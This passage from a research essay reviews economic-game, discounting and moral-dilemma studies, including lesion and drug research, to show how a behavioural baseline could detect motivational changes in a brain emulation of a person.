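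None of these measures isolates a single trait. Chuang and Schechter (2015), in *Stability of Experimental and Survey Measures of Risk, Time, and Social Preferences*, note that the amount sent in a trust game depends on generosity and attitude to risk as well as trust, and that the amount returned partly reflects generosity.

In the strategy method, a player states a reply to every move the other player could make, and the researcher then applies the reply to the actual move. An ultimatum responder, for example, says yes or no to every possible offer. In a study by Volk and colleagues, players filled in a table stating what they would contribute for each of the 21 possible average contributions by the others, from 0 to 20. The method suits a baseline because one session records a complete set of replies, and the emulation can fill in the same table without facing the same opponents.

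### Inequality aversion

The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed in 1999 that people dislike unequal outcomes, and usually dislike having less than others more than having more. If player A receives *a* and player B receives *b*, A's satisfaction (U) is:

U = a − α(b − a) if A has less

U = a − β(a − b) if A has more

Here α measures how much A minds being behind, and β how much A minds being ahead. The model assumes that β is at least 0, less than 1 and no larger than α.

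Suppose a proposer offers $2 out of $10 to a responder with an α of 0.5. Accepting would leave the proposer with $8, so the responder's satisfaction would be 2 − 0.5 × 6, or −1. Rejecting leaves both with nothing, which is worth 0, so the responder rejects. For an offer of *s* dollars below $5, accepting is worth *s* − 0.5(10 − 2*s*), or 2*s* − 5. This is negative for offers under $2.50, so the responder rejects them.

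Researchers can reverse the calculation to estimate α from a person's lowest acceptable offer, which is 10α ÷ (1 + 2α). Someone who rejects $2 and accepts $3 has an α between 0.33 and 0.75. With offers in steps of 25 cents, someone who rejects $2.25 and accepts $2.50 has an α between 0.41 and 0.5.

The model describes individuals less well than groups. Brosig, Riechmann and Weimann (2007), in *Selfish in the end?*, tested it on 40 German students who each made decisions in ten games. In eight of them, both players started with 500 points. The student could take some of the other player's points in four of these "take" and "give" games, and could only give points away in the other four. The last two games were prisoner's dilemmas, in which the student could repay another player's cooperation or exploit it. At the first session, only about 10% of the students made choices that fitted the model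 in all ten games. A baseline should therefore keep the raw choices as well as any estimates of α and β.

### Playing the same game again

Brosig and colleagues repeated the ten games twice within three months, each time with new partners and no feedback about other players' choices. The students became much more selfish. In the take game where each point taken gained them one point, they took an average of 278 of the other player's 500 points in April, 415 in June and 491 in July. One student took nothing in any of the four take games in April or June, then took everything in all four in July. If an emulation had made the July choices, researchers would probably have blamed the scan for the change.

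In each type of game, everyone who made exactly the same choices in all three sessions was strictly selfish. Brosig and colleagues speculate that students found that selfishness didn't make them feel bad, or felt they had already done their duty.

Sass and Weimann, in *The Dynamics of Individual Preferences in Repeated Public Good Experiments*, invited people back up to four times at one-week intervals. The participants learned nothing about others' behaviour or their own earnings until the end. Contributions still fell, mainly because people who at first contributed only when others did became free riders, who contribute nothing.

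Volk and colleagues saw no such decline. They tested 72 people at a European university, retested them after two and a half months, and tested 68 of them again after five months. Average contributions were 9.1, 10.1 and 10.3 tokens. The researchers used the tables of replies to sort people into conditional cooperators (who contribute more when others do), free riders and others. From one session to the next, 66% of people kept their type, and 50% kept the same type in all three sessions. More than half of the free riders changed type after the first session.

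A person's type is too coarse to serve as a baseline. In Volk and colleagues' first two sessions, it would have matched a randomly chosen stranger's about 43% of the time, because most people are conditional cooperators. A perfect copy is therefore only about one and a half times as likely as a stranger to have the same type as the original. The full table of 21 replies is more informative.

The best evidence for stability comes from a study with many more choices per person. In *The Many Faces of Human Sociality* (Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk, 2018), 174 students in Zurich made the same 117 choices twice, three months apart. Each choice was between two ways of dividing money with another player, and the cost of helping or harming that player varied. The students fell into three types, and both the types and who belonged to each were stable.

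| Type | Share of students | When ahead | When behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly altruistic | About 40% | Pays 86 cents to give the other player $1 | Pays 19 cents to give the other player $1 |
| Moderately altruistic | About 50% | Pays 15 cents | Pays 7 cents |
| Behindness averse | About 10% | Pays nothing significant | Pays 78 cents to cost the other player $1 |

The first two types will pay a little to help someone who already has more, which Fehr and Schmidt's model rules out. The prices also help explain why Brosig and colleagues saw so much selfishness. In their take and give games, a $1 benefit to the other player never cost less than 50 cents, so a typical moderate altruist would have looked completely selfish. But the prices were the same in April and July, so they cannot explain why generosity declined. A baseline should include some very cheap chances to help, or it may not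 distinguish a mildly kind person from an indifferent emulation.

Choices have been less consistent over longer gaps. Chuang and Schechter compared villagers' choices in rural Paraguay across several years. For 41 people who played an anonymous dictator game in 2007 and a very similar one in 2009, the correlation between the two years was −0.11, with a 95% interval from about −0.40 to 0.21. If the true correlation were zero, the smallest detectable change in a player's choice would be 2.8 standard deviations, or about 7,500 of the 14,000 guaraníes that each player had to divide. Answers to survey questions about trust were more stable. For example, stated trust in fellow villagers correlated at 0.53 over the same two years.

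Chuang and Schechter suspect that some players did not fully understand the games, because the typical participant had only five years of schooling. Bruhin and colleagues checked each student's answers to a comprehension quiz before starting. A baseline should also include a quiz, to help tell cognitive errors from motivational ones.

Other retests have also given mixed results. Chuang and Schechter's review lists a correlation of 0.69 over a year for a trust game, but from only 22 students. *On the Stability of Social Preferences in Inter-Group Conflict*, a study of Austrians around the 2016 presidential election, found social preferences largely stable over three months.

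### Agreement between different games

A person who plays one game the same way every time may still be more or less generous in another. *Extending the cooperative phenotype* (2017) reports that people who cooperated in one game tended to cooperate in others, in a sample of more than 7,000 participants in Norway, Sweden, Austria and the United States. *Conditional cooperation* (Eichenseer and Moser, 2019) found that a prisoner's dilemma identified conditional cooperators in a public goods game well, but identified selfish players imperfectly.

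Bruhin and colleagues used their three types to predict how the students would behave in trust games and in games with rewards and punishments. The predictions were almost as good as those from a separate model of each student. Their one failure was predicting that behindness-averse students would never return money in the trust games, when in fact these students did so if it was not too expensive.

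*Social preferences are stable over long periods of time* (Carlsson, Johansson-Stenman and Pham, 2012) followed about 200 households in one Vietnamese village through four requests for contributions. Villagers gave money for a bridge in 2005 and 2009, contributed labour to it in 2010, and played a public goods game for cash in 2011. Correlations between the events ranged from 0.14 to 0.37. These are impressive given how much the requests differed, but they compare households rather than individuals, so the same person may not have decided each time.

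Results from these games don't agree closely enough for one game to replace another, so researchers should compare results game by game, as with risk tasks. If the emulation gave less than the person in several games, a general loss of generosity would be a more likely explanation.

### The Social Value Orientation slider

Social Value Orientation is the weight a person gives to another's outcome relative to their own. The psychologists Ryan Murphy, Kurt Ackermann and Michel Handgraaf published a slider measure of it in 2011. A person makes six choices, each from a row of nine ways of dividing points with a stranger. One row runs from 100 points for the person and 50 for the stranger to 50 for the person and 100 for the stranger. The score is an angle:

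angle = arctan[(average for the other − 50) ÷ (average for self − 50)]

Suppose a woman keeps an average of 85 points and gives 70. Her angle is arctan(20 ÷ 35), or about 30 degrees. If her emulation keeps 90 and gives 60, its angle is 14 degrees. The usual cut-off between "prosocial" and "individualistic" is about 22 degrees, so she would be labelled prosocial and her emulation individualistic. Their angles differ by about 16 degrees, which is more informative than the labels alone.

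A person's choices vary between sessions even when measured on a finer scale. Bakker and Dijkstra (2021) retested 86 students after three months and found a correlation of 0.60. The smallest detectable change is therefore about 1.75 standard deviations. If angles have a standard deviation of 15 degrees, that is 26 degrees, so the woman's 16-degree difference from her emulation could be noise. Averaging six independent sessions before the scan and six after would lower the threshold to about 11 degrees. The slider is short enough to repeat at every session, and people can use it without guessing what the other player will do.

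### Beliefs about the other player

In the trust game and the public goods game, people's choices depend on what they expect from others. The Paraguayan receivers returned an average of 44% of the tripled money, so senders got back about 1.3 times what they had sent. Someone who expected that return could send money out of self-interest alone, but someone who expected to get back only 25% of the tripled money would expect to lose a quarter of whatever they sent. If an emulation sent less than the person had, it might have become more suspicious of others rather than less generous.

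Researchers can separate the two by asking both the person and the emulation how much they expect to get back, and paying them for accurate predictions. They should ask at the same point in every session, because thinking about the other player may affect the choice. They should also include choices that depend less on expectations. A dictator does not need to predict a reply, and Volk and colleagues' table specifies what the others contribute. A conditional cooperator who matches others' contributions would give 10 tokens when expecting 10 and 4 when expecting 4, but would fill in the table the same way both times.

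### Experience with the games

Playing a game can teach people about other players or themselves. One Paraguayan who sent everything in the 2002 trust game and got nothing back told a researcher in 2007 that he had learned his lesson. Chuang and Schechter also cite two studies in which people who had taken part in earlier experiments behaved more selfishly in later ones.

Repeated sessions average out noise, but they may also change how the person plays. If someone gave $10, $6 and $2 in three sessions, the average of $6 would be a poor prediction for a fourth. An emulation that remembered all three might reasonably give $2 or less.

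Researchers could have the person practise until their choices stop drifting, then begin the baseline. If the choices keep drifting, researchers should compare the emulation's results with the trend rather than the average, and estimate further drift by retesting living volunteers. Withholding each game's results until the end would prevent players from learning about one another, although Sass and Weimann found a decline even then.

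Spacing out the sessions may also help. Carlsson and colleagues describe moral licensing, in which people who have recently done something good feel entitled to be more selfish, and the reverse, in which people compensate for a recent bad act. They expected these effects to be small when requests were months or years apart. The baseline dictator game should not come straight after a session in which the person gave a lot to charity, unless the emulation will go through the same sequence.

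### Being observed

People may give more when others can see what they do. In the 2009 Paraguayan games, players sent a randomly chosen recipient an average of 2,510 guaraníes when neither would learn the other's identity, and 3,010 when both would. In the Vietnamese study, the strongest correlation was between what villagers gave in 2005 and in 2010, the two times they gave publicly. Carlsson and colleagues suggest that the correlation partly reflects a stable sensitivity to social pressure.

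The simplest way to hold beliefs about being watched constant is to tell the person and the emulation the same thing about who will see their choices, and to ask each whether they believe it. An emulation may doubt that anything it does is private. Researchers could also have the person play the dictator game both anonymously and publicly. The difference in how much they give would estimate how much they respond to being watched, a trait that may itself be worth preserving.

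### The choices on offer

The economist John List reported in 2007 that people gave much less in a dictator game when they could also take money from the other player. Giving nothing is the most selfish choice in the ordinary game, but a middling one when taking is allowed. The amount a person gives therefore depends partly on the other choices available.

Brosig and colleagues' games differed in a similar way. At the first session, the same students played four take games and four give games, all of which offered an equal split. Only 19% took everything they could in all four take games, but about 80% gave nothing in all four give games. Giving would have put them behind the other player, whereas not taking only stopped them from getting further ahead.

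As with the wording of dilemmas, the options and prices should therefore stay the same for the emulation. Recording both giving and taking games would also show whether a fault affected only one kind of choice. For instance, an emulation might remain unwilling to take from others but lose the person's readiness to give.

### Whether games predict giving elsewhere

In *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games*, Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2015) had the same people play several games, observed their social behaviour in the field, and asked about their past behaviour. The games explained both poorly. The later journal version also pooled earlier studies. The average correlation between games and field behaviour was 0.14, which accounts for about 2% of the differences between people. Only about 40% of the correlations were statistically significant.

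Carlsson and colleagues are more optimistic. Choices in their 2011 game correlated at 0.20 with what households had given to the bridge from their own money six years earlier. They argue that single acts would correlate weakly even if people were perfectly stable. Suppose half of a population never gives to charity, and the other half gives to any particular charity with a probability of 20%. The correlation between giving to one charity and giving to another is then only 0.11, even though nobody's generosity changes.

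By their argument, games may measure something lasting even when the correlation is low. But that does not make games good predictors of what a particular person will do. Even for one game, how well it predicts depends on which choice and which behaviour researchers compare. Carlsson and colleagues also mention a study in Peru in which people who returned more in a trust game were more likely to repay their loans, while the amount people sent had no significant relation to repayment.

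If an emulation plays a game differently from the person, that can be evidence of a fault even if the game doesn't predict donations, because the test is whether the emulation makes the choices the person would have made. A match is harder to generalize to behavior outside the laboratory. An emulation could divide $20 just as the person did but stop sending money to a struggling brother, and only a record of what the person used to send would reveal the change.

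## Choosing between real and hypothetical stakes

Researchers can ask someone how they would divide $20 with a stranger, which gives a stated preference, or hand over $20 and see how they divide it, which gives a revealed preference. An emulation might have no use for whatever the person was paid, or no legal right to own it. If the person played for cash and the emulation for imaginary cash, any difference between their choices could come from the stakes rather than the scan.

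### The case for each kind of preference

Economists have traditionally dismissed statements about preferences as "cheap talk", because speakers lose nothing by making false ones. *How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) describes a company where two thirds of the employees surveyed said they were saving too little. A third of those said they would raise their pension contributions within two months, but almost none did.

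Choices can also mislead. Beshears and colleagues distinguish the preferences that choices reveal from normative preferences, which represent a person's actual interests, and list five conditions under which the two tend to differ: accepting a default, complicated options, inexperience, marketing, and costs and benefits that arrive at different times. At four companies, 25% to 43% of new employees were in the pension plan after six months if they had to opt in, compared with 86% to 96% if they were enrolled by default. New credit card holders paid four times as much in fees as experienced ones, probably because they were still learning to avoid them.

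Timing can make a person's choices contradict each other. Suppose someone gives everything after today half weight, and a task takes 4 units of effort on the day it is done and brings 6 units of benefit later. Well in advance, the effort and the benefit both count half, so the task is worth 3 − 2, or +1, and the person sincerely plans to do it. On the day, the effort counts in full, so the task is worth 3 − 4, or −1, and the person doesn't do it.

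Beshears and colleagues conclude that economists should give self-reports some weight without taking them at face value. They cite a survey in which 70% of American smokers said they wanted to quit. An account of what smokers want should include that response.

A baseline has to record what the person would say and do, including mistakes, so that researchers can look for the same pattern in the emulation. It can do this without settling which preferences are the true ones. If the pattern changes, stated preferences help researchers judge whether the person would have welcomed the change. For example, if a smoker said in every session that he wanted to quit, and his emulation never asks for a simulated cigarette, the change is one he would have welcomed.

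The work on pensions also suggests a precaution. Every question should require an active answer, with no option selected in advance.

### Patience

Real payment seems to matter least for delay discounting. *Delay Discounting of Real and Hypothetical Rewards* (Madden, Begotka and colleagues, 2003) describes an experiment in which 20 students chose between money now and $10 after delays of six hours to a year. They did this once for imaginary money and once knowing that they would receive one reward drawn at random. For the group, a reward typically lost half its value at a delay of about 238 days when the money was imaginary and 227 days when it was real. Individual discount rates in the two conditions correlated at 0.92.

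Madden and colleagues advise caution. Only one of the 216 choices in the "real" condition had consequences. The students also completed both conditions within about an hour, so they may have remembered their answers, despite 20 minutes of arithmetic in between. An earlier study by Johnson and Bickel (2002) paid each participant several rewards, of up to $250, but could afford only six participants. Five showed no effect of payment, and the sixth discounted imaginary money more steeply than real money.

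Larger studies have had similar results. In *Paid and hypothetical time preferences are the same*, Brañas-Garza and colleagues (2023) found little difference between real and hypothetical choices in a laboratory experiment in Spain and in bigger experiments in the field and online. They also point out that real payments can distort measures of patience, because money due later is often more trouble to collect. Someone who takes $50 today over $60 next month may be avoiding a second trip to the laboratory. An emulation would have no trip to make, so it could look more patient than the person.

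Real and hypothetical choices may not match for every reward. Rasmussen and colleagues report that people discount real and hypothetical food similarly, but that smokers in one study discounted real cigarettes more steeply than hypothetical ones. For money, a baseline can rely mainly on hypothetical questions.

### Risk, giving and reasoning

Real stakes make more difference to gambling. The economists Charles Holt and Susan Laury reported in 2002 that people grew more cautious as the real payoffs of a set of lotteries increased, while increasing imaginary payoffs had little effect. Xu, Pan and colleagues (2016) found in *Real and hypothetical monetary rewards modulate risk taking in the brain* that people playing the balloon task took fewer risks after a loss when the money was real. Even a perfect emulation could therefore seem more reckless than the original person if it played for imaginary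 money and the person had played for cash.

Paying people does not guarantee that a risk measure will predict how they live. In *The Convergent and External Validity of Risk Preference Elicitation Methods*, Bokern, Linde and colleagues (2023) gave 4,282 Dutch workers four incentivized tasks and four self-rating questions. One in five received payment for a randomly chosen task, earning €77 on average. The researchers compared the results with seven kinds of real behaviour, such as holding investments or being self-employed, mostly using official records. Each self-rating was associated with at least six of the seven, while each paid task was associated with at most three. A gap remained after correcting for measurement error, so the low repeatability of risk tasks cannot fully explain it.

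Mata, Frey and colleagues (2018), in *Risk Preference*, argue that researchers should judge the two approaches by evidence rather than by a general suspicion of self-reports. The Dutch results are a further reason to include self-ratings alongside paid gambles in a baseline.

For generosity, *Differential effects of real versus hypothetical monetary reward magnitude on risk-taking behavior* cites significant differences between choices made with real and imaginary money in sharing and ultimatum games. A 1999 review of 74 experiments by Colin Camerer and Robin Hogarth found that payment tended to make people less generous. Payment most often left average performance unchanged but usually reduced the spread of answers. If some of that spread is within-person noise, paid sessions would also make smaller changes detectable against the baseline.

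Money has much less effect on mistakes in reasoning. Benjamin Enke and colleagues (2023) tested 1,236 students in Nairobi on four well-known biases, including anchoring, in which an irrelevant number shifts an estimate towards it. Very high stakes made the students take 40% longer to answer but barely improved their answers. Researchers could therefore record a person's characteristic errors without paying for correct answers.

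### Profiting from another person's pain

*What we say and what we do* (FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues, 2012) reports the most dramatic gap between words and deeds. Twenty people each received £20 and made 20 decisions. In each, they could spend up to £1 to weaken or prevent an electric shock to someone they had just met. They watched the shocks on a prerecorded video that they believed was live. At the end, a random draw could multiply their remaining money by up to ten. Another 26 people read a short description of the experiment and said what they would do.

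Participants who only imagined the choice said they would keep an average of £1.53, and just 7% said they would keep anything. Those who faced the real choice kept an average of £12.52, and every one of them kept something. When the researchers described the experiment to 88 other people, 74% wrongly expected participants to cause less harm when the choice was real.

The written version asked a single question and the real one required 20 decisions, so the two groups differed in more than the stakes. FeldmanHall and colleagues therefore tested three other imaginary versions. A longer description narrowed the gap in how much people kept, and working through the 20 decisions on a computer narrowed it further. In the last version, people met the other participant and felt a sample shock but knew that the money and the later shocks were imaginary. They kept about as much as people in the real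 experiment.

Much of the original gap may therefore have arisen because the description lacked detail, rather than because no real money was at stake. The final version had only 15 participants, and if their choices varied as much as those in the real experiment, the comparison could have missed a difference of about £3. Still, this method offers a way to test moral choices that nobody should carry out. Researchers could take the person through a detailed, step-by-step imaginary version and give the emulation the same one.

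### Shocking one mouse to spare five

FeldmanHall and colleagues put different people in each condition, so their results do not show whether someone's imagined choices predict that same person's real ones. *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets, 2018) examined this with a version of the trolley problem. Students rated ten hypothetical dilemmas. One to two weeks later, 192 of them entered a laboratory with two cages wired to a shock machine. After 20 seconds, five mice in one cage would apparently receive a very painful but non-lethal shock, unless the student pressed a button to send it to a single mouse in the other cage. No mouse received a shock. Another 83 students rated the dilemmas and then only read a description of the mouse scenario.

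Some 34% of the students who read about the choice said they would let the five mice be shocked, compared with 16% of those who faced it. Students' ratings of the ten dilemmas predicted their answers to the imaginary mouse question. Each extra point of approval for sacrifices, on a five-point scale, multiplied the odds of choosing to shock the single mouse by 2.14. For the apparently real choice, the odds were multiplied by 1.35, which was not statistically distinguishable from no effect. The ratings did, however, predict how quickly students pressed the button, how much they doubted their decision and how uncomfortable they felt.

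This is weaker evidence against hypothetical dilemmas than it may seem. The published statistics imply a 95% interval of about 0.7 to 2.7 for the 1.35, and that range includes the 2.14 for the imaginary version. One yes-or-no choice is also a noisy measure, especially when 84% of people make the same choice. Many students doubted the setup, too. On average, students put the chance that no shock would come at 55%, although Bostyn and colleagues got similar results after excluding those who were certain that none would.

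Other psychologists objected. Bialek (2019) rejected the conclusion that hypothetical dilemmas reveal little about real moral decisions, and Colman, Gold and Pulford, in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, pointed out that earlier studies had already compared the two. In addition, the victims were mice, whereas the ten dilemmas were about people.

Bostyn and others later repeated the experiment with people as the victims and real shocks. *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* reports two studies in which 794 people could let two volunteers receive a painful shock or redirect it to a third. This time, answers to hypothetical dilemmas moderately predicted what people did. In an essay for general readers, *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality*, Bostyn calls the connection "only very modest".

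Each participant faced the same choice again after watching the volunteers receive the shocks. About a third switched, mainly to spread the pain fairly, and according to Bostyn the first decision did not predict the second. A drawback of real stakes is that each choice changes the situation for the next one. An emulation that remembered redirecting a shock to one volunteer might spare that volunteer the next time, as the original would have. Baseline sessions with real consequences should therefore involve new recipients each time.

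### What could serve as payment for an emulation

The options below are extrapolations from this research on living people.

| Stakes | Best use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Imaginary money | Patience | The emulation may report what it remembers about itself |
| Money that a trustee holds for the emulation | Repeating the games the person played for cash | Money may be less useful to it |
| Gifts to relatives or causes the person chose | Generosity, and choices between recipients | Results also depend on its feelings about the recipients |
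| Things both can enjoy, such as music or calls with a friend | Patience and willingness to make an effort | Their appeal may depend on its surroundings |
| Extra running time | Whether the emulation wants anything at all | The person cannot receive it beforehand |

Imaginary stakes are the easiest to keep the same, but they share the weakness of self-descriptions, since the emulation may answer from memory.

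A trustee could get around the law by spending the emulation's winnings as it instructed, but the money would still be less useful to the emulation than it was to the person. Someone with rent to pay might keep $15 of a $20 windfall, while their emulation, which pays no rent, might give $15 away without having become any kinder.

Gifts avoid part of this problem, because $20 is worth as much to the person's sister after the scan as before it. The person can choose the recipients and make the same choices during the baseline, such as $50 for the sister today or $60 next month. Researchers should also find out how much the gifts matter to the person. If a woman is indifferent between $8 for herself and $20 for a food bank, a $20 gift is only an $8 stake for her. Gifts would give almost no incentive to someone who cares about nobody else.

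Extra running time for the emulation might be the strongest incentive. But the baseline has no equivalent reward, and results for one kind of reward don't reliably carry over to another. In Skrynka and Vincent's study, for example, fasting reduced people's patience for food much more than their patience for money. There is also an ethical problem if losing a game means being switched off sooner. Researchers could offer extra hours only as a bonus on top of a guaranteed amount, and use them to check whether the emulation will work for any reward at all, rather than to compare it with the person.

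### Matching the stakes and measuring the gap

The safest rule is to use the same format before and after the scan. If the emulation will answer hypothetical questions, the person should answer the same ones. If it will decide about real gifts, the person should too, with the same amounts and the same chance that a choice will be carried out.

The person should also do some of the tasks for real money before the scan, even if most of the baseline is unpaid. Paying for one randomly selected choice per session keeps the cost down while giving the person a reason to take every choice seriously. Suppose a woman says in six unpaid sessions that she would give a stranger an average of $8 out of $20, but gives an average of $5 in six paid ones. If her emulation later gives $5 of real money, it matches her, but someone who had recorded only her unpaid answers would wrongly conclude that it was $3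 less generous than she was.

The gap is uncertain. If her answers vary between sessions with a standard deviation of $2, and the noise in each session is independent, the 95% interval for her $3 gap runs from about $0.70 to $5.30. The gap applies only to her and to this game, so researchers shouldn't adjust her answers using another person's gap, or use her gap from the dictator game to adjust her answers about gambling.

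The emulation should face both formats if it can, because a change in the gap between them could point to a motivational error. Suppose it still says it would give $8 but actually gives $1, so the gap grows from $3 to $7. With six sessions in each format before and after the scan, that $4 increase would exceed the noise threshold of about $3.20. An unpaid test alone would miss the change, because the emulation's hypothetical answer still matches the person's exactly.

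Real stakes work only if the emulation believes in them. The students with the mice could see the cages, but an emulation in a simulated room would have good reason to suspect that the promised consequences outside it weren't happening. Researchers could have the sister call to confirm that the money had arrived, both during the baseline and when testing the emulation. After each session, they should also ask the person or the emulation how likely they thought their choices were to count.

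## Checking that the battery would notice a motivational error

A person could give the same answers about honesty for years and keep giving them after losing any wish to be honest. A test based on those answers would be highly repeatable but would not detect the change. Researchers therefore need evidence that a battery's scores change when motivation does. They have no faulty emulations to test it on, but they can study people whose motivation changed after brain damage, disease or medication while most of their abilities survived.

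### A man who passed the usual tests

Schneider and Koenigs (2017), in *Human lesion studies of ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, recount the case of EVR, a patient whom Eslinger and Damasio described in 1985. EVR had been prudent at home and at work before surgeons removed a brain tumour when he was 35. The operation damaged both sides of his ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), the lower inner part of the frontal lobes. He became too unreliable and disorganized to keep a job and went bankrupt in an ill-advised business. His marriage ended, and he eventually had to move in with his parents. Yet he scored normally or better on almost every standard test of language, intelligence, attention and planning.

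A mostly cognitive battery like Linssen and Koene's would probably have found little wrong with EVR. Questions about proper conduct might have missed the change too, because such patients keep their abstract knowledge of social life despite disastrous judgment in practice (Greene and Haidt, 2002).

People with vmPFC damage are an imperfect model of a motivational error because the damage can also affect cognition. Schneider and Koenigs describe studies in which these patients thought of fewer workable solutions to open-ended problems. The experiments also compare patients with other people, not with their own records from before the damage. A comparison with the person's own baseline should be more sensitive. If a measure has a retest reliability of 0.67, scores from two strangers typically differ 1.7 times as much as two scores from one person, which makes the same shift harder to detect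 in a comparison between strangers.

### Dilemmas after frontal damage

In *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements* (2007), Koenigs, Young and colleagues gave 50 scenarios to six people with vmPFC damage, 12 with damage elsewhere in the brain and 12 healthy people. The six had IQs from 84 to 143. Using interviews and relatives' reports, a psychologist rated five of them as severely impaired in empathy, embarrassment and guilt, and the sixth as mildly to moderately impaired.

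| Scenarios | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No moral issue | 18 | No significant difference between groups |
| Impersonal harm, such as diverting a runaway boxcar towards one person | 11 | No significant difference |
| Personal harm, easy to judge, such as abandoning a baby to avoid caring for it | 8 | All the patients refused, like almost everyone else |
| Personal harm, hard to judge, such as smothering a baby to save a group | 13 | Patients' odds of approving were 4.7 times those of healthy people and 5.4 times those of people with other damage |

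Easy cases work well for exposing an emulation that answers at random, but neither they nor cases like the switch dilemma revealed the motivational error. To catch it, a baseline needs many hard cases in which someone directly harms another person.

Suppose a woman approved of 30% of the 13 hard dilemmas before the scan. If her emulation's odds of approving were 4.7 times as high, it would approve of about 67%, or nearly five more dilemmas. At the 14% reversal rate Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found, ordinary wavering would change her total by more than three only about 1% of the time. But the 4.7 is a rough figure from six patients and only just reached statistical significance. Other teams have found the same tendency, and *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making* cites two further studies.

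Patients with this damage also pay too little attention to intentions, judging attempted and accidental harms mainly by their outcomes, according to *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage*. Sacrificial dilemmas don't test this, because the person in the story always acts intentionally. A few cases in which someone tries to poison a colleague and fails, or poisons one by mistake, would test it with little extra effort.

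### Games after frontal damage

In *Economic Games Quantify Diminished Sense of Guilt* (2009), Krajbich and colleagues had six people with vmPFC damage play dictator, ultimatum and trust games. The patients gave away significantly less than the control group and were less trustworthy. Krajbich and colleagues fitted a model in which people dislike unequal payoffs, with separate terms for guilt and envy, and found that the patients were unusually insensitive to guilt. They had normal expectations of the other players, and their choices were no more erratic than the control group's, so suspicion and random play don't explain the result.

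Results from other games are less consistent. Koenigs and colleagues discuss an ultimatum study in which patients with ventromedial prefrontal damage rejected unfair offers unusually often, which they attribute to poorly controlled frustration. In *Investment and repayment in a trust game after ventromedial prefrontal damage*, patients sent more money than the control group. They invested about as much with a human partner as in a matching game of chance, whereas healthy people invested less when they thought a person would decide the outcome.

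The same damage can therefore make someone look meaner in one game and more trusting in another. If an emulation gave $3 less than the original as a dictator and sent $3 more in a trust game, an overall generosity score would not change. Researchers should decide before the retest which pattern across the games would count as a loss of concern for others.

### Patience after frontal damage

Studies of delay discounting disagree. In *Dissociable elements of human foresight*, Fellows and Farah (2005) gave 27 hypothetical choices to 12 people with vmPFC damage, 13 with damage to other parts of the frontal lobes, 13 with damage outside the frontal lobes and 26 healthy people. The delay at which money lost half its value was typically 59 days for the vmPFC group, 53 for people with damage outside the frontal lobes, and 83 for both the healthy group and people with other frontal damage. None of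 the planned comparisons showed that frontal damage made people less patient.

*Myopic discounting of future rewards after medial orbitofrontal damage in humans* (Sellitto and colleagues, 2010) reports the opposite. Patients with damage to the medial orbitofrontal cortex, a region that overlaps the vmPFC, discounted money, shopping vouchers and food more steeply than either control group. Those with larger lesions in one part of the region discounted more steeply. A later review, *The neurobiology of intertemporal choice* (Sellitto, Ciaramelli and di Pellegrino, 2011), points out that the damage in some of Fellows and Farah's patients had spared the medial orbitofrontal cortex.

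The size of the reward may matter as well. Ciaramelli, De Luca and colleagues (2021), in *The role of ventromedial prefrontal cortex in reward valuation and future thinking*, tested 12 people with vmPFC damage and 41 healthy people. The patients were less willing to wait than the healthy group when the delayed reward was €1,500 or $2,000, but not when it was €80 or $100. People are usually more willing to wait for larger sums, but the patients hardly showed this effect. On a scale from 0 to 1, where higher scores mean more willingness to wait, the healthy group scored 0.14 higher for the large reward than for the small one, while the patients scored 0.01 higher.

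A baseline should therefore include some large hypothetical sums, with results reported separately for each size. Averaging across sizes, as is usual with Kirby's questionnaire, could hide the fault. Even so, the gap between the groups was only about one standard deviation, which is too small to detect reliably by comparing single sessions.

The wording of the test can hide part of the fault. When Ciaramelli and colleagues had people imagine a personal event at the time of the later reward, the patients became more willing to wait, much as healthy people did. An impatient emulation might therefore pass if its questions mentioned its granddaughter's wedding and the person's questions had not.

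An emulation that is more patient than the original person is as suspect as one that is less patient. *Reduced Sensitivity to Sooner Reward During Intertemporal Decision-Making Following Insula Damage* (2016), by Sellitto, Ciaramelli and colleagues, reports that people with damage to the insula, a region involved in bodily feelings, discounted delayed money less than the control groups did.

The patients in the 2010 study chose impatiently but did not rate themselves as impulsive. This is direct evidence that self-ratings can miss a motivational error.

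### Dementia, Parkinson's disease and drugs

The behavioural variant of frontotemporal dementia often changes people's conduct before it noticeably damages their memory. *Mapping the brain atrophy mediating increased impatience for reward in frontotemporal dementia* reviews the few earlier studies of how people with this dementia discount delayed rewards. Most suggest that they are less patient than healthy people. In one, they discounted more steeply than both healthy people and people with Alzheimer's disease, regardless of which pictures they had just seen. Another found no difference between the groups. Since this dementia eventually impairs thinking too, it is weaker evidence about motivation than a small, stable lesion.

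Parkinson's disease offers something like the hypothetical dopamine fault in reverse. Doctors treat it with drugs that replace or imitate dopamine, and some patients who take them begin to gamble or spend compulsively, often stopping when the dose is reduced. *Translational tests involving non-reward* lists Parkinson's among the conditions in which people tolerate delay less well, and reports that pathological gamblers tend to choose riskier options and discount the future more steeply. But the disease depletes dopamine, so comparing patients with healthy people can't isolate the effect of the drugs. Testing the same patients at different doses would isolate it better. A compulsion may also appear only when something triggers it. Someone who can't resist slot machines might still answer 27 questions about money sensibly, which is a reason to run some sessions in a setting like Bruder and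 colleagues' virtual casino.

Drugs can shift moral choices in healthy people as well. In 2010, the neuroscientist Molly Crockett and colleagues reported that citalopram, an antidepressant that acts on the chemical messenger serotonin, made volunteers less likely to approve of harming one person to save several in emotionally charged dilemmas. It also made them less likely to reject unfair offers in the ultimatum game. In the group's 2015 study, volunteers chose between extra money and fewer painful shocks, either to themselves or to a stranger. Citalopram made people give up more money to prevent shocks to either. Levodopa, a dopamine drug used for Parkinson's, reduced the extra weight people gave to the stranger's pain over their own.

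These results suggest a way to get the evidence that lesion studies lack. Healthy volunteers could take the whole battery several times on a placebo and then on a drug with a known effect, without the volunteers or the testers knowing which was being given. If researchers could not tell the drugged sessions from each volunteer's baseline, they would have little reason to trust the battery to detect a faulty emulation. A drug with a mild effect would make this a demanding test, and researchers could run it today.

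### Cognitive errors that look like new preferences

An emulation that misreads questions or loses track of the numbers will make some choices at random, and on many tasks random choices look like a preference.

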